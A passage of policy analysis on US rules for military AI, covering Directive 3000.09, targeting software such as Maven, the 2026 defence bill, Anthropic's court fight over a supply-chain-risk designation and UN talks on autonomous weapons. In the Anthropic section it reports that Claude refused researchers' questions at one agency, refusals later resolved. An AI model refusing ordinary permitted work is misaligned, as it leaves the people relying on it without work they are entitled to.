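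The directive also requires developers to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request instructions from an operator. These requirements are much easier to check than "appropriate judgment", because testers can measure whether a drone leaves its area.

### Does the directive cover Maven?

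In their policy memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the directive does not cover decision-support systems. A system that chooses and ranks the options influences the decision before a person makes it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think officials have neglected these systems because leaving the final decision to a person seems to preserve human judgement. The directive would require three senior officials to approve a drone that picks out a truck by itself in an empty desert, but not software that ranks a thousand buildings in a city for crewed aircraft to bomb.

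Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such software and to keep records of how the software reached its recommendations. They also want the software to undergo legal review as a "means or method of warfare", as new weapons already do. Lawyers would have to ask before a war what the system can and cannot recognise, instead of leaving each commander to find out during one. In the 2026 defence act, Congress ordered a common framework for assessing AI models, but the Pentagon had not completed it when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote.

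CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions instead. If Maven counted as a weapon, it would probably be a semi-autonomous one, because a person selects the targets. It would then have to meet the testing rules but still wouldn't need the three officials' approval, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from their review. To require their approval, the Pentagon would have to rewrite the exemption too.

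The Pentagon replies that commanders already answer for every strike. An official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tool they use. Another argument for keeping the directive narrow is that developers sometimes retrain Maven's models overnight, and a review by three senior officials after every change would leave troops with worse software for months.

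The Pentagon is right about the law, since an officer cannot escape his duties by blaming a program. But holding officers responsible after a strike is a poor substitute for testing the software beforehand. A commander answers for his pilots too, and the military still certifies their aircraft before they fly. A sensible compromise would be to review only the functions most likely to cause a wrongful strike, such as nominating targets, ranking them and estimating civilian harm. Officials could approve developers' testing methods for those functions once, then let developers release updates that pass the same tests.

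### The doctrine and the memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that it has a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop" and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

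This would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, but it is unclear which actions AI would initiate. People would lose very little control if software sent a drone to take a second look at a suspicious truck, but a great deal if it fired at the truck unless someone objected within ten seconds. The doctrine also presents this shift as a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon.

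The same document warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation is no replacement for human thinking. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It also has new material on reducing civilian harm. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision took several years, so it was probably not a response to the Iran war. The 2018 edition is still the only public one, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much weight the warnings have.

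On 5 June Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum whose main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI. In it, he told the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It bars the use of AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance of Americans.

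The memorandum also replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and the guidance that went with it, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). The Biden administration's rules had covered one kind of decision support by prohibiting agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested the system and trained staff oversaw it. The updated directive would be an obvious place to restore that rule.

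The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and by early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had reissued the directive. It could have done so privately, since it revised the targeting doctrine without announcing the change, but on the available evidence the 2023 text is still in force. Officers therefore have a new doctrine that anticipates more autonomy, while the directive does not mention decision support.

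### The defence bill

Congress may write some of these rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted it. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but explains more of what the phrase would require:

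- People must be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control.
- The system must give them enough data to monitor it, and must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon's testing office must check that systems work in realistic conditions.
- The Pentagon must keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

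The record of failures could be the most useful part, because one headquarters could learn from another's mistake before repeating it. The testing is less certain to happen, because Congress would be giving the testing office more work while the administration's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to choose nuclear targets. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

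None of this is law yet. Negotiators were still working on the final bill in the second half of November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain because the parties disagree about Iran and the size of the defence budget.

In some areas, the Pentagon is moving ahead without waiting for Congress. On 30 November the leaders of Project Agincourt, which is setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, wrote that the defense secretary could delegate his existing authority if Congress passes no legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that they also planned to send implementation guidance to the armed forces by 4 December. The new command may therefore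 start writing its own procedures before the directive or the defense bill is ready.

### Anthropic's two limits

While officials were revising their policies, Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the military could use its AI model, Claude. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department. In January 2026 the department asked for unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to WFMD, an American radio station. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and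 that humans should make the final decision to use force.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either use. Hegseth still insisted that Anthropic allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended to protect government systems from sabotage.

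He used two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again in August. In the introduction to her August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". She found the designation unlawful under the first statute, which is about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI.

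The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a financial loss to one company against court supervision of military technology during a war. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, and the majority held that this person need not be hostile.

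Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also told the department that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission, and the majority considered that fear reasonable. However, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, and Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

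The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible because the statutes have different definitions, but their views of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for public speech. The appeals court found that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and that its advocacy played no part. Both relied on the same basic facts and record, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

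The Pentagon can therefore exclude Anthropic from its contracts and forbid contractors to use Claude in Pentagon work. Other agencies can still use Claude, and contractors can use it for other customers, MeriTalk reports. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged them to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings.

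### Should a supplier set such limits?

The government's best argument is that military decisions should stay under democratic control, and neither voters nor Congress can dismiss the head of a private company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that authority over military operations belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". A supplier also knows little about a particular operation. If its contract bans "fully autonomous weapons", somebody has to decide whether the ban covers a ship's defence system that fires by itself, and a commander under attack cannot wait for the company's lawyers to settle the question.

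Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. An aircraft maker does not usurp military authority by setting a maximum speed, and an air force that wants to fly faster can buy another aircraft. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials supported the company in court. They argued that no company could promise to develop AI safely if the Pentagon could punish it for any safeguard it disliked. They also pointed out that Hegseth had announced the decision four days before the formal determination meant to justify it.

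The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but refused to put that in the contract. It may have wanted to avoid a supplier's interpretation of vague terms, which is a legitimate concern. But "all lawful purposes" is a much weaker limit than it sounds, because neither the law of armed conflict nor Directive 3000.09 bans fully autonomous weapons, and a secretary of defense can change the directive without asking Congress. Anthropic's clause would have bound the Pentagon even if Pentagon policy changed.

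A limit that both sides agree on in advance is also less dangerous than an unexpected refusal. A planner who knows beforehand that Claude cannot control a drone can choose different software, while an analyst whose model suddenly declines to summarise a report during a battle has no time to switch. The government had good reason to object to unexpected refusals, but that is mainly a reason to test the model and write a clearer contract. The Pentagon could also have bought from another supplier without designating the company a security risk. That designation was a much heavier penalty, and it also affected other firms' work for the Pentagon.

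Neither of Anthropic's limits would have stopped the most important uses of Claude in the Iran war. A weapon isn't fully autonomous if a person approves each target, even when a language model helped to rank a thousand of them. The clause on fully autonomous weapons, like the directive, therefore didn't cover AI that helps people choose targets. Congress could close this gap with one rule for every supplier.

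### Military AI in international agreements

The broadest international text on the subject is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, agreeing to use military AI in line with international law, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, test systems throughout their lives and keep the ability to switch them off. They also promise to train the people who use or approve AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The declaration covers military AI in general, so it applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons. But it isn't legally binding, and it has no inspectors to check whether states comply.

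The UN talks in Geneva could produce stronger rules, but only for weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Before the review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

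The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The committee wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people,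 with restrictions on the rest.

China has taken a position between these camps. It has not endorsed the Political Declaration, but in a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the others. The paper described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control for its whole mission, gives people no way to stop it, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself to do things its makers did not expect. If a weapon must have all five features, the ban would cover almost nothing, because commanders are unlikely to want a weapon they can't stop and the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore support such a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to build.

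| Text | Legal force | Covers decision-support systems? | Main demands on people in command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binding | Yes, if their advice leads to an attack | Verify targets, weigh civilian harm and cancel unlawful attacks |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not binding | Yes | Train staff, test systems and keep a way to switch them off |
| China's proposal, 2022 | A proposed ban and regulation | No | Never use "unacceptable" weapons, and keep control of the others |
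| Geneva instrument, due by 2028 | Undecided | No, unless experts widen its scope | Undecided |

Supporters of a binding treaty could also negotiate outside the consensus rule. In October, 163 states, more than belong to the Geneva convention, backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. A group of governments gave up on consensus over landmines and wrote their own treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew after Russia invaded Ukraine. Even so, most governments still belong to the landmine treaty, and its members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might restrain many armies, but probably not the few that are building the most advanced systems.
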